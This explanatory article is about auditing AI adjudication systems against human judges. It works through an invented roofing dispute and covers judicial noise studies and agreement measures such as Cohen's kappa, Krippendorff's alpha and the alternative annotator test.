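# Auditing automated adjudicators against human judges

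## What an automated adjudicator is and what checking it against judges means

An adjudicator is a person with the authority to decide a dispute or claim, such as a judge, an arbitrator whom the parties appoint by contract, or a hearing officer in a government agency who rules on, say, disability benefit claims. An automated adjudicator is software that makes these decisions or drafts them for a person to sign. An audit is a planned check, by someone able to report failure, of whether the software behaves as its makers or users claim. Since the software stands in for people, the natural way to audit it is to compare its decisions with theirs. The auditor then has to decide which features of the decisions to compare and what a match would prove.

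### One invoice, two deciders

In an invented case, a builder named Reyes agrees to put a new roof on Hill's bakery for $40,000. After removing the old roof, he finds two rotted beams, replaces them and bills Hill another $6,000. Hill pays the $40,000 and refuses the rest. She cites a contract clause under which the owner owes nothing for extra work unless she agreed to it in writing before it began. Reyes replies that he telephoned first and that Hill told him to do whatever the roof needed. The file holds the contract, the invoice, photographs of the beams, a statement from each side, and an email in which Hill thanked Reyes for the new beams the day after he finished them.

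An arbitrator's decision on this file has five parts, even if she writes it as continuous prose. She finds the facts: the beams were rotten, the call took place, and Hill said roughly what Reyes remembers. She chooses the law, here the writing clause and the doctrine of waiver, under which a party who leads the other to believe that a term will not be enforced can lose the right to enforce it. She applies the law to the facts and concludes that Hill's words on the call waived the clause. She decides the outcome, which is $6,000 to Reyes. Finally, she gives the parties a page or two of reasons for the result.

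Now a program receives the same file and also drafts an award for $6,000. The draft does not mention waiver. It relies on Hill's email as her written agreement, which is a mistake because the clause requires agreement before the work and Hill sent the email afterward. Anyone who read only the last line of each award would see no difference.

The five parts matter because judges have begun to hand single parts to AI models. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) reports that a South African judge had ChatGPT reconcile car payments. That is fact-finding, which may be most of the case in a dispute over a debt. UChicago News reports that a US federal appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. That judge was applying the words of a contract to an agreed fact, although the point did not settle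 the appeal.

### Predictors, risk scores and language models

Talk of "AI judges" runs together systems that work quite differently.

A statistical predictor estimates what a court will do. Its developer collects past cases, records the result and a few features of each, and fits a formula that turns features into a probability. One of the simplest formulas, naive Bayes, starts from the overall odds of success and multiplies them by a ratio for each feature, as though the features were unrelated. Suppose that builders win 60 per cent of claims like Reyes's, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and that an itemised invoice appears in 80 per cent of the claims they win and 40 per cent of those they lose. The invoice then doubles the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent, in a calculation that uses neither the telephone call nor the writing clause.

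The US Social Security Administration, which decides disability claims, built a predictor of this type. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*. It estimated the chance of an award from data in the case-management systems, and staff used the estimates to move likely awards up the queue. The agency kept the probabilities from its adjudicators to avoid swaying them. The model marked about 10 per cent of cases as likely awards, although the average rate of fully favourable decisions was 2.5 to 3 per cent. That gap is tolerable in a tool that sorts a queue but would be disastrous in one that granted benefits. Predictors can also imitate individual judges. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes training "specialist" models on the past decisions of identified judges and a "generalist" on the decisions of many, so that researchers can put the same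 case to all of them and compare the results.

A risk score is also a probability, but it concerns what a person will do, and a judge takes it as advice. The usual example is a bail score, which estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Nothing in Reyes's claim really corresponds to this, because the dispute is about what has already happened. In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, Hasday (2025) regards bail scores as robot judges in essence, because they effectively decide many cases even though the judge may override them. He cites research on one large American city where judges accepted the recommendation about 80 per cent of the time. He has a point about the scores' influence, but the distinction between risk scores and automated adjudicators is still worth keeping for an auditor, because later events can show whether a forecast about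 a released defendant was right but not whether Hill waived the clause.

The software that drafted the award for Reyes is a large language model. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, defines such models as systems that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. In use, the model takes in a text and computes a probability for each word or fragment that could come next; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Given the file and an instruction to write an award, the model produces the findings, law, result and reasons in this way. The software looks up precedents or checks the date of an email only if the developer has built those functions around the model. Fluent text can therefore contain cases that do not exist,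 a fault called hallucination. The guidance also warns that the models' account of the law often relies heavily on American and historic material.

A language model that drafts awards is an automated adjudicator. A predictor or a risk score becomes one only when someone treats its output as the decision, and agencies can gradually start doing this. The Social Security Administration has a second predictive model, which identifies impairments that usually lead to an award, and Glaze and colleagues report that it let the agency skip hearings in such cases. The agency's Insight software, by contrast, checks draft decisions for roughly 30 kinds of quality problem and does not decide any part of the claim.

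One organisation can offer both a predictor and an adjudicator. The American Arbitration Association and its international arm, AAA-ICDR (2025), announced an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes argued on documents alone. It drafts awards, which a human arbitrator then revises and issues. In March 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), they added a "Resolution Simulator", which gives parties a non-binding forecast before they file.

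### Outcomes, sensitivity and reasons

An auditor with both awards in the bakery case can compare them in three respects.

Outcomes are the easiest to compare because only the results are needed. On the original file, the arbitrator and the software award the same amount, to the dollar. But a program that awarded every builder the full invoice would also have matched the arbitrator, and so would the 75 per cent predictor if it were set to rule for the more likely winner.

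Sensitivity is how far the decision moves when a feature of the case changes. To measure it the auditor edits the file and runs the case again. Removing every mention of the telephone call takes away the arbitrator's ground for waiver, and removing the email takes away the software's ground for finding written consent:

| File | Arbitrator awards | Software awards |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | $6,000 | $6,000 |
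| Without the email | $6,000 | $0 |
| Without the telephone call | $0 | $6,000 |

The two deciders agree on the case that arose but disagree on both slightly altered versions of it. An auditor can also change a fact that should be irrelevant, such as whether Reyes runs a struggling family firm or a national chain, and check whether either award changes.

Reason agreement is the extent to which the system relies on the same facts, rules and precedents as a human on the same case. It is harder to check because written reasons may not show what a decision relied on. Suppose a second version of the software produces a draft that cites the telephone call and the doctrine of waiver, just as the arbitrator did. The auditor deletes the call from the file, and the new draft still awards $6,000, this time because of the email. The written reasons matched on the complete file, but the award did not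 depend on the call. In the lecture that UChicago News covered, Eric Posner, a law professor at Chicago, said that language models produce plausible legal arguments, but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". He sees a similar gap between how judges justify decisions in public and how they reach them. An auditor comparing two opinions therefore cannot take either as a sure record of how its decision was reached.

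Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that an AI judge is undesirable in principle, however far the technology advances. His reason is that even a system that accurately predicted how a good judge would decide a case would do so through correlations in things like the syntax of legal texts. If he is right, a system could agree with judges on every outcome and still lack something that matters in a judge. Outcome agreement alone cannot answer his objection, even if one rejects his conclusion.

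A system can also rely on the same facts and law as the arbitrator but reach a different outcome. A third version might cite the call, apply waiver, and respond to both deletions as the arbitrator's reasoning would predict, but hold that "do whatever the roof needs" was too vague to waive anything and award Reyes nothing. This system would fail a comparison of outcomes, though many arbitrators would call its award respectable while saying they would have decided differently.

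### Deciding as judges do and deciding correctly

The claim that an automated adjudicator decides as judges do is different from the claim that it decides correctly on the law and the facts. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other, since judges make mistakes and can share habits that depart from the written rule.

Hasday illustrates this with baseball, where a radar system has called balls and strikes in the highest tier of the American minor leagues. Nobody disputes that it is more accurate than the human umpires, who get about 8 per cent of these calls wrong. But the rulebook describes a three-dimensional strike zone, so a pitch that clips the bottom of its front or the top of its back is arguably a strike, even if it passes mostly outside the zone. Umpires usually call such a pitch a ball, as players and fans expect. On that reading of the rule, a machine that followed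 the rulebook would usually disagree with the umpires about these pitches. Baseball later changed its electronic zone to a two-dimensional one and was still debating further changes when Hasday wrote. It had to decide what the machine should do before it could judge how well the machine performed.

Law mostly has no independent way to check whether a decision is correct. Glaze and colleagues observe that the accuracy of disability decisions is hard to verify because many agency policies and the medical evidence are open to interpretation. Auditors therefore use human decisions as the standard, and can easily go from saying that a system matches the judges to saying that it gets cases right. Which of these two standards should count is a separate dispute.

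An old dispute about judging affects how far the two claims diverge. Formalism means deciding by the stated legal rule and precedent alone, without regard to sympathy or the fairness of the result. Legal realists reply that experience, social context and a sense of fairness also shape judges' decisions. *The Judge Variable* repeats an old jibe to this effect, that law is what the judge had for breakfast. In the bakery case, a formalist would say that the arbitrator found a waiver because the doctrine required one. A realist would suspect that she didn't want Hill to keep two new beams for nothing, and that the doctrine gave her a respectable way to prevent it.

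A system that applies the stated law accurately will resemble judges if they are formalists, but it could resemble them poorly if realists are right about how judges decide. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, found such a difference between the language model GPT-4o and federal judges. Precedent influenced GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the opposite was true of the judges.

The type of law also matters. A rule ties a result to something definite, as the writing clause does by requiring written agreement before the work begins. A standard requires an evaluation, such as whether $6,000 was a reasonable price for two beams. The New Digest's *AI and The Ordinance of Reason* describes the usual trade-off, in which rules are predictable but rigid and standards are flexible but fuzzy. American disability law contains both. The statute requires an "inability to engage in any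 substantial gainful activity" because of a medical impairment, which leaves much to judgment. The agency's "Grid Rules" then direct a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled" from factors such as the claimant's remaining capacity for work, age, education and job history.

When a machine and a judge differ over a rule, one of them has usually made an error that an auditor can find, like the misuse of Hill's late email, but when they differ over a standard, there may be no error to find. The line between rules and standards is not always clear. The writing clause looks like a rule until someone pleads waiver, and then the arbitrator has to judge what a few words on the telephone would have led a builder to believe. Rules and standards are types of law, whereas formalism and realism are accounts of how a decider treats law of either type. A formalist can apply a standard by following what earlier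 courts held to be reasonable.

### Courts that already use such tools

The question has become practical in courts as well as in arbitration. In late 2025, researchers at Northwestern University surveyed 502 randomly selected US federal judges, of whom 112 answered. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that 61.6 per cent of respondents used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026) puts weekly or daily use at 22.4 per cent. Because fewer than a quarter of the judges responded, those interested in AI may be overrepresented. Using an AI tool for some part of judicial work is also very different from letting it draft a ruling.

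The Los Angeles Superior Court is piloting a system from the company Learned Hand that prepares draft rulings and analytical memoranda in civil cases. The pilot runs to early 2027, according to *У судах Каліфорнії тестують систему штучного інтелекту для допомоги суддям*, a report from the Ukrainian legal news site sud.ua. The company says that judges will still make the final decisions. Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Judicial Simulation*, call this kind of arrangement the "simulated judgments" model, in which the language model contributes to the opinion and the judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility.

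Judiciaries have begun to put that division of labour in writing. South Africa's judges resolved in July 2026 that human decision-making must remain central, though Mawson found their draft policy still unfinished in October. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports a position statement from Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales. It says that AI tools must not determine the outcome of a case, and that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work. When Birss used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023, he explained that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. This was a small-scale check of a machine against a judge, and it worked because he could have written the passage himself.

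## How much human judges disagree with one another

Unlike Birss, who knew the answer for his one passage, an auditor who tests a system on hundreds of cases cannot know every answer in advance. She needs a human benchmark, a set of human decisions to compare with the system's. Other judges might have decided some of those cases differently, and the more often they would have, the less the system's agreement with any one judge proves.

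### Claims that depend on who hears them

The best-known figures come from American asylum cases. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed government records that included 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5 per cent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another. Half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians that differed from the court's average by more than 50 per cent.

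A clerk assigns applications at random, so over many cases these two judges should receive a similar mix of strong and weak claims, even though they don't decide the same ones. If that holds, then on the same 100 Colombian claims, one judge would have granted about 88 and the other about 5, so they would have disagreed on at least about 83. These two are the extremes of the court, and most pairs of judges would disagree less.

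Gaps between courts are harder to interpret. JURIST (2007), in a news item on the same study, reports that Chinese applicants had a 76 per cent chance of success in Orlando and 7 per cent in Atlanta. Applicants in the two cities may have had different histories and lawyers, and Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that the quality of legal representation strongly affected the result. But they also found that grant rates varied with the judge's gender and previous work experience, which have nothing to do with the applicant. These decisions are about twenty years old, so the exact rates shouldn't be taken as current.

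In the US disability system, about 1,500 administrative law judges hear disputed claims in 162 offices, and a successful claimant typically receives around $270,000 in lifetime benefits. Glaze and colleagues cite a 1978 study that found wide disparities between judges, apparently driven by subjective factors, and report that the disparities persist. They blame insufficient training, personal shortcuts, loosely written policies and the lack of a clear standard of quality.

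According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, immigration law scholar Stephen Legomsky concluded in a response to *Refugee Roulette* that some of the inconsistency in asylum decisions may have to be tolerated. But if the law tolerates different decisions in similar cases, it is unclear to an auditor which one the automated system should have matched.

### The same sixteen files for 208 judges

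Court records always leave some doubt about whether the cases were alike, but an experimenter can remove it by giving every judge the same file. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) describes a survey in which interviewers visited 264 US federal judges in late 1979 and asked them to sentence sixteen invented offenders. Each file stated seven facts: the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age, record and role, whether he had pleaded guilty, the amount of money, and either his use of a weapon or his membership of a criminal organisation. The judges could choose any combination of prison, supervision and fine.

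The researchers then analysed the sentences of 208 judges, dividing the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, among its sources. For prison time, differences between the cases accounted for 45 per cent of the variance and differences in the judges' overall severity for 21 per cent. The remaining 34 per cent came from interactions, mostly differences in how much weight each judge gave to a particular fact. The largest of these differences was over the type of crime, with judges disagreeing about how serious robbery was compared with fraud. For supervised time, the case explained only 1 per cent of the variance and the judge 55 per cent.

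The judges also disagreed about what the punishment was for. The interviewers asked them to pick a main goal for some of the sentences they gave, from a list that included deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution. In most of the sixteen cases, no goal was chosen by a majority.

The judges saw seven facts on a card rather than a real case file, and more detail might have reduced their disagreement. Clancy and colleagues doubt that it would have made much difference, citing research in which people who sentenced or paroled offenders used no more than about five factors. Still, they offer their figures as signs of disagreement rather than precise measures of disparity in real courts. The survey also predates the federal sentencing guidelines.

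### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, use that word for unwanted variation between decisions that ought to be the same, whether the deciders are judges, doctors or food inspectors. They divide it into components, which a small invented example can separate. Four judges sentence the same robber and the same fraudster, with these results in years:

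| Judge | Robbery | Fraud | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Average for the case | 7 | 3 | 5 |

Judge A is two years harsher than average in both cases, and Judge B is two years more lenient in both. These differences in average severity are called level noise. Judges C and D give the same average sentence, but C treats the two crimes as equally serious, while D gives the robber nine times as long a sentence as the fraudster. Differences in how judges rank or weigh particular cases are called pattern noise.

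The total, called system noise, follows from a formula that *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article applying the framework to cancer radiotherapy, also sets out:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Each term is a standard deviation, so it has to be squared to give a variance before terms from unrelated sources can be added. In the table, the four judges' averages differ from the overall average of five years by 2, 2, 0 and 0 years. The mean of the squares is 2, so level noise is √2, or about 1.4 years. After adjusting for each judge's severity, each of C's and D's sentences still differs from the case average by two years, while A's and B's match it. The mean square is again 2, so pattern noise is also about 1.4 years. Every sentence in the table is exactly two years from the average for its case, so system noise is two years, and its square equals the sum of the other two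 variances (2² = 2 + 2).

The same arithmetic converts the federal judges' percentages into years. If all of the 34 per cent is pattern noise, the sums of squares that Clancy and colleagues published imply level noise of about 2.7 years and pattern noise of about 3.4 years. The combined system noise is about 4.3 years, compared with an average prison sentence of seven years in the survey.

Some pattern noise comes from variation within one judge over time. This is occasion noise, and it includes the effects of fatigue, mood and haste. Separating it out gives a fuller version of the formula:

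system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Occasion noise is difficult to measure because the same judge has to decide the same case twice without remembering the first decision. The federal judges sentenced each offender once, so any effect of a bad mood is counted in their pattern noise. Researchers have looked for indirect evidence, and *Generative Gap Filling (2026)* collects some of it. One well-known study found that favourable parole rulings became less common as a session went on and more common again after the judges' meal breaks. Critics replied that much of the pattern came from the order of the cases, which was not random. Another study found that Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

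*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 22,361 bail hearings before 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, suggests that many differences between judges are stable habits. In each hearing, the magistrate either granted a personal bond, which releases the defendant without upfront payment, or required a secured bond. The researchers modelled each magistrate's decisions with a small decision tree, a flowchart that reaches a decision after at most five yes-or-no questions. For 17 of the 21, the tree reproduced at least 85 per cent of the decisions it covered. The trees differed greatly between magistrates. For defendants aged 24 or younger, two magistrates' trees gave opposite answers in 94 per cent of cases.

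Before fitting these trees, the researchers removed about 18 per cent of cases because no good model of that magistrate could explain them. They read 100 of the removed cases and found errors on forms, criminal records from other counties, and details from the hearing, such as how violent a family assault had been. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) distinguish true noise, such as the influence of fatigue, from facts that a judge sees but the data omit. An auditor who works only from court data can easily mistake the effect of those facts for noise, and may then count a judge's attention to a relevant fact as inconsistency.

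Manchanda and colleagues also compared similar cases. A magistrate treated two similar defendants alike 76 per cent of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55 per cent of the time. The first figure is a useful but rough measure of self-consistency, because the cases were similar rather than identical and the hardest ones to explain had been excluded. The researchers call the second figure close to random guessing, but 50 per cent is the wrong figure for chance here. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of all the cases, and two people who refused at random at that rate would agree 71 per cent of the time. It is puzzling that the magistrates agreed less often than that, although differences in how often each granted bonds may explain part of the shortfall.

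Software can remove much of this variation. A program that always returns the same decision for the same file has no occasion noise, and if it replaces every judge on a court, severity no longer differs between courtrooms. The program can still be wrong. In Nesterak's interview, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman distinguishes bias, the average error, from noise, the variability of error. The mean squared error is the sum of their squares. If the right sentence is five years, judges who average five years with noise of two years have a mean squared error of 4, while a program that always imposes eight years has no noise and a mean squared error of 9. This calculation requires a known right answer, which an auditor of legal decisions seldom has.

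### The agreement ceiling

Disagreement among judges limits how well any system can agree with them. Suppose that 60 of every 100 arbitrators who read the file on the bakery roof would award Reyes his $6,000. Draw two of them at random. The chance that both would award the money is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, and the chance that both would refuse it is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, so they agree 52 per cent of the time. In general, if a share *p* of judges would grant a claim, two judges drawn at random agree with probability

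*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Now take a machine that always gives the majority's answer. It awards Reyes the money, and 60 per cent of arbitrators agree with it. Its agreement with a randomly drawn judge is

max(*p*, 1 − *p*)

which is simply the larger of the two shares. No system can do better on that case. If it grants the claim, it agrees with the share *p*. If it refuses, it agrees with the rest. If it sometimes does one and sometimes the other, its agreement lies between the two. A randomly drawn judge behaves like this last kind of system, granting the claim with probability *p*, which is why a second judge does worse than the majority machine unless the judges are unanimous or evenly split. The machine's advantage is greatest when three quarters of judges lean the same way. It then agrees with 75 per cent of them, while two judges agree 62.5 per cent of the time.

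Averaging the larger share over all the cases in the test gives the agreement ceiling, the highest agreement with a randomly drawn judge that any system could reach. Take 100 cases, of which 60 are clear and 40 contested:

| Cases | Share of judges who would grant | Two judges agree | Majority machine agrees with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 clear | 95% | 90.5% | 95% |
| 40 contested | 60% | 52% | 60% |
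| All 100 | – | 75.1% | 81% |

The best possible score on these cases is 81 per cent, so a system that scores 78 per cent is only three points below it. An auditor should be suspicious of a score of 95 per cent, because only luck, an error in the estimated shares or prior access to the decisions could produce it.

The majority machine agrees with judges more often than they agree with each other, but this doesn't show that its judgment is better. One reason is that most judges would grant each claim in the table, so a program that granted everything without reading the files would also score 81 per cent. Measures that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, would show that this program's agreement with judges is no better than chance.

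Agreement figures cannot be used to determine whether the majority is right. Suppose the law supports the majority in the 60 clear cases but the minority in the 40 contested ones, perhaps because most judges share an outdated reading of a statute. The majority machine then decides 60 per cent of the cases correctly. A randomly drawn judge decides 73 per cent correctly, since she is right in 95 per cent of the clear cases and 40 per cent of the contested ones. If the majority is instead right in every case, the machine decides all of them correctly and the judge decides 81 per cent correctly. The agreement figures are the same in both situations, 81 per cent for the machine and 75.1 per cent for the judges.

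The ceiling is also hard to estimate. Most trial courts produce only one decision per case, which is not enough to estimate *p*. With two independent decisions on each case, an auditor can estimate how often judges agree, but the ceiling remains uncertain. An agreement rate of 75.1 per cent could mean a ceiling of 75.1 per cent, if judges are either unanimous or evenly divided on every case, or 85.4 per cent, if every case divides them about 85 to 15. To narrow that range, the auditor needs more judges to decide at least some of the cases.

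### Choosing the benchmark

The auditor also has to decide whose decisions count, and each choice rewards a different kind of system.

Using one judge as the benchmark costs least. If she is a named individual, a system scores well by imitating her, including her severity and habits. The agreement ceiling does not apply, because it concerns a judge drawn at random, and a system trained on one person's past decisions can learn her pattern. A system that copied Judge D would score very well against D but poorly against C. Even on simple questions, the choice of person affects the score. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, had people label material such as the sentence "He drinks milk" as plausible or implausible. Noise in the labels changed the measured performance of ChatGPT by more than 4 per cent, and that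 of human test-takers by almost 10 per cent in some cases.

Using a panel's majority decision removes much of the variation between individual judges. Scoring a system against that decision rewards it for finding the view that most judges share and penalises it for siding with a respectable minority. It also gives a 95–5 case the same weight as a 60–40 case, unless the auditor records the votes. Small panels are also unreliable in contested cases. When 60 per cent of all judges would grant a claim, a majority of a three-judge panel will grant it only about 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of a nine-judge panel only 73 per cent. A system could therefore match the view of most judges and be marked wrong because the panel happened to go the other way.

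The full distribution of judges' decisions keeps information that a majority vote discards. If a system attaches a probability to its decision, the auditor can check whether that probability is near 60 per cent when 60 per cent of judges would grant the claim. This test favours systems that identify contested cases. But if the auditor compares the decisions themselves with the distribution, the best match is a system that grants such claims at random, six times in ten, which preserves the element of chance that troubled critics of asylum courts. For sentences and money awards, the auditor can instead check whether the system's figure falls within the judges' usual range. A ten-year sentence where the judges average seven is unremarkable if their sentences for that case have a standard deviation of more than four years. However, careless judging can make the range so wide that almost any result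 would pass.

The last option is to use the best-regarded judges, on the theory that the system should learn from good rather than average judging. These judges are hard to identify, because reputation may reflect eloquence or seniority. Glaze and colleagues point out that the rate at which reviewers send disability decisions back depends partly on who the reviewers are, so having few reversals on appeal is not a fully objective test either. Choosing the judges with whom colleagues most often agree would favor the majority view again. The Social Security Administration's Appeals Council, which reviews disability decisions, tried to define quality without counting votes: a decision had to be factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and compliant with policy. An auditor could pick judges whose decisions meet those criteria, but she would need to check how often two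 reviewers applying the criteria reach the same verdict.

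## Measuring agreement between machine and human outcomes

Once the auditor has chosen whose decisions count, she needs a measure of how well the software's outcomes match the judges'. The simplest is raw agreement, the percentage of cases in which both reach the same outcome. Anyone can understand it and check it by hand, but it misleads when one outcome dominates, because a program can then score well by giving that outcome in every case. In one study of human rights cases, always predicting "violation" would have scored 77 per cent.

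### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce. Suppose the software and a judge decide the same 100 claims:

| | Judge grants | Judge denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software grants | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Software denies | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 claims. To find chance agreement, imagine that each decided at random but kept its own grant rate of 80 per cent. Both would grant 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, of the claims and both would deny 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, so they would agree 68 per cent of the time. Kappa is the agreement they achieved above chance, divided by the most they could have achieved above chance:

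κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. The program that grants everything gets 0 because its raw agreement equals its chance agreement.

A kappa of 0.375 is "fair" on the scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, which researchers still quote. Such labels are of limited use because kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the deciders. If the software and the judge had each granted half of the claims and still disagreed on 20, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent and kappa 0.6. A better comparison is the kappa between two judges on the same cases. If they reach only about 0.4, the software agrees with the judge about as well as another judge would.

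Kappa compares two raters who have both decided every case. An auditor often has decisions from several judges, with gaps where a judge did not hear a case, and for this she can use Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is how often two decisions would differ if drawn at random from all the decisions, whoever made them. The 100 claims above produced 200 decisions, 160 grants and 40 denials, and two drawn at random differ about 32 per cent of the time. The software and the judge differed 20 per cent of the time, so alpha is about 0.38, almost the same as kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) explains that alpha allows any number of raters, tolerates missing decisions and lets the analyst define how far apart two outcomes are. An auditor of arbitration awards can therefore treat $5,500 and $6,000 as a small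 disagreement and $0 and $6,000 as a large one.

### When nearly every decision is the same

Kappa and alpha both become erratic when one outcome is rare. In each row below, the software and the judge agree on 96 of 100 claims and split evenly over the other four:

| Both grant | Both deny | Disagree | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 2 | 4 | 96% | 0.48 |
| 95 | 1 | 4 | 96% | 0.31 |
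| 96 | 0 | 4 | 96% | −0.02 |

Changing two shared denials into shared grants lowers kappa from moderate to slightly worse than chance, although raw agreement stays the same. Alpha is within 0.01 of kappa in every row. When both deciders grant nearly everything, chance agreement is also close to 96 per cent, so the formula divides one very small number by another. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, encountered this "kappa paradox" on rating scales where one score made up most of the ratings. On a count that varied more, the study's kappas were 0.85 and 0.91, depending on how heavily the formula penalised large differences.

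Researchers have responded to the paradox in opposite ways. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared the stage at which systems from OpenAI and Anthropic failed when they made commercial recommendations. The stages matched in 95.1 per cent of cases, but over 96 per cent of each company's failures came at the first stage, so chance agreement was 93.0 per cent and kappa only 0.29. The study treats the low kappa as less misleading than the raw agreement. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) left kappa out because its test sets were deliberately unbalanced. It reported raw agreement together with PABAK and AC1, two alternatives that calculate chance agreement differently. PABAK fixes chance agreement at 50 per cent for a two-way decision, while in AC1 it falls as one outcome becomes more common. For the first table of 100 claims, where kappa is 0.375, PABAK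 is 0.60 and AC1 is 0.71.

These alternatives can give scores that are far too high. If two programs each grant 96 per cent of claims at random, independently of each other, they agree 92 per cent of the time. Their kappa is correctly 0, but their PABAK is 0.85 and their AC1 is 0.92. Menzner and Leidner warn that both measures can be positive for raters who decide independently. They advise researchers to name their main measure in advance, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards.

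They also recommend measuring agreement on positive and negative decisions separately, which is probably the most useful step for an auditor. In the table of 100 claims, the software and the judge issued 160 grants between them, and 140 of these were in claims that both granted, so their agreement on grants is 87.5 per cent. They issued 40 denials, of which 20 matched, so their agreement on denials is only 50 per cent, which shows the auditor where the software is weak. If the sample contains only two or three denials, she needs more to judge how the software handles them, whichever formula she uses.

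### Which way the disagreements go, and for whom

Suppose a second program also agrees with the judge on 70 grants and 10 denials, but denies the other 20 claims, all of which she granted.

| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Judge grants, software denies | 10 | 20 |
| Judge denies, software grants | 10 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.375 | 0.41 |
| Alpha | 0.38 | 0.38 |

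Kappa is slightly higher for the second program, so an auditor who published only kappa would rank this harsher program first, even though all its disagreements with the judge hurt claimants. The program grants 70 per cent of claims, while the judge grants 90 per cent. Two raters with different grant rates agree less often by chance, so the same raw agreement produces a higher kappa.

She can detect this by counting the disagreements in each direction. If each of the 20 were equally likely to go either way, a 20–0 split would occur in about two of every million audits, and a split at least as uneven as 13–7 in about a quarter of them. A 13–7 split would therefore be weak evidence of a lean.

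An overall figure of 80 per cent can also hide differences in how the software treats different groups. Suppose 80 of the 100 claimants had lawyers, and the software matched the judge in 70 of their cases, or 87.5 per cent. It matched her in only 10 of the 20 cases without a lawyer, which is no better than tossing a coin. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that legal representation strongly affected asylum decisions, so it is an obvious characteristic to check, along with nationality, language and sex. The auditor should also count the disagreements in each direction within each group. A program could match the judge 80 per cent of the time for both men and women, but differ from her mostly in favour of the men and against the women.

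### The alternative annotator test

None of these figures settles whether the software could take a judge's place. Its kappa with one judge depends on which judge the auditor picked. An alpha calculated over several judges and the software together describes the whole group, in which one odd member can go unnoticed. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, devised a procedure for the replacement question. They wrote it for annotators, the people who label texts or images for research, but an auditor could apply it to three or more judges who have decided the same cases. With Judges A, B and C it runs as follows:

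1. Leave out Judge A and keep the decisions of B and C.
2. In each case, check whether the software or A better matches B and C. If B, C and the software all granted a claim that A denied, the software did better. If the software and A match B and C equally well, record a tie.
3. Calculate the share of cases in which the software did at least as well as A, and the share in which A did at least as well as the software. Ties count towards both shares.
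4. Subtract a margin from A's share, to reflect the cost of employing a human, and run a statistical test of whether the software's share is larger than what remains. If it is, the software has won against A.
5. Repeat the steps for B and C, tighten the threshold to allow for having run several tests, and count the wins. The software passes if it wins against at least half of the judges.

The choice of margin can change the result. Suppose that over 100 cases the software matched Judge A's colleagues better than she did in 5, she matched them better in 13, and the two tied in 82. Counting ties for both, the software's share is 87 per cent and A's is 95 per cent, so the software would not win with a margin of zero. But Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 when the humans are trusted experts. Subtracting this reduces A's share to 75 per cent, and the software wins comfortably.

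Calderon and colleagues recommend smaller margins for cheaper labour, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts' time costs more and experts are more reliable. That is sensible for a researcher with thousands of restaurant reviews to label. But in a court, the institution saves the money while the mistake harms the person who wrongly loses a claim. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that the user can justify and list the consequences of mistakes as one consideration, so an auditor of an adjudicator would find it hard to justify a margin much above zero.

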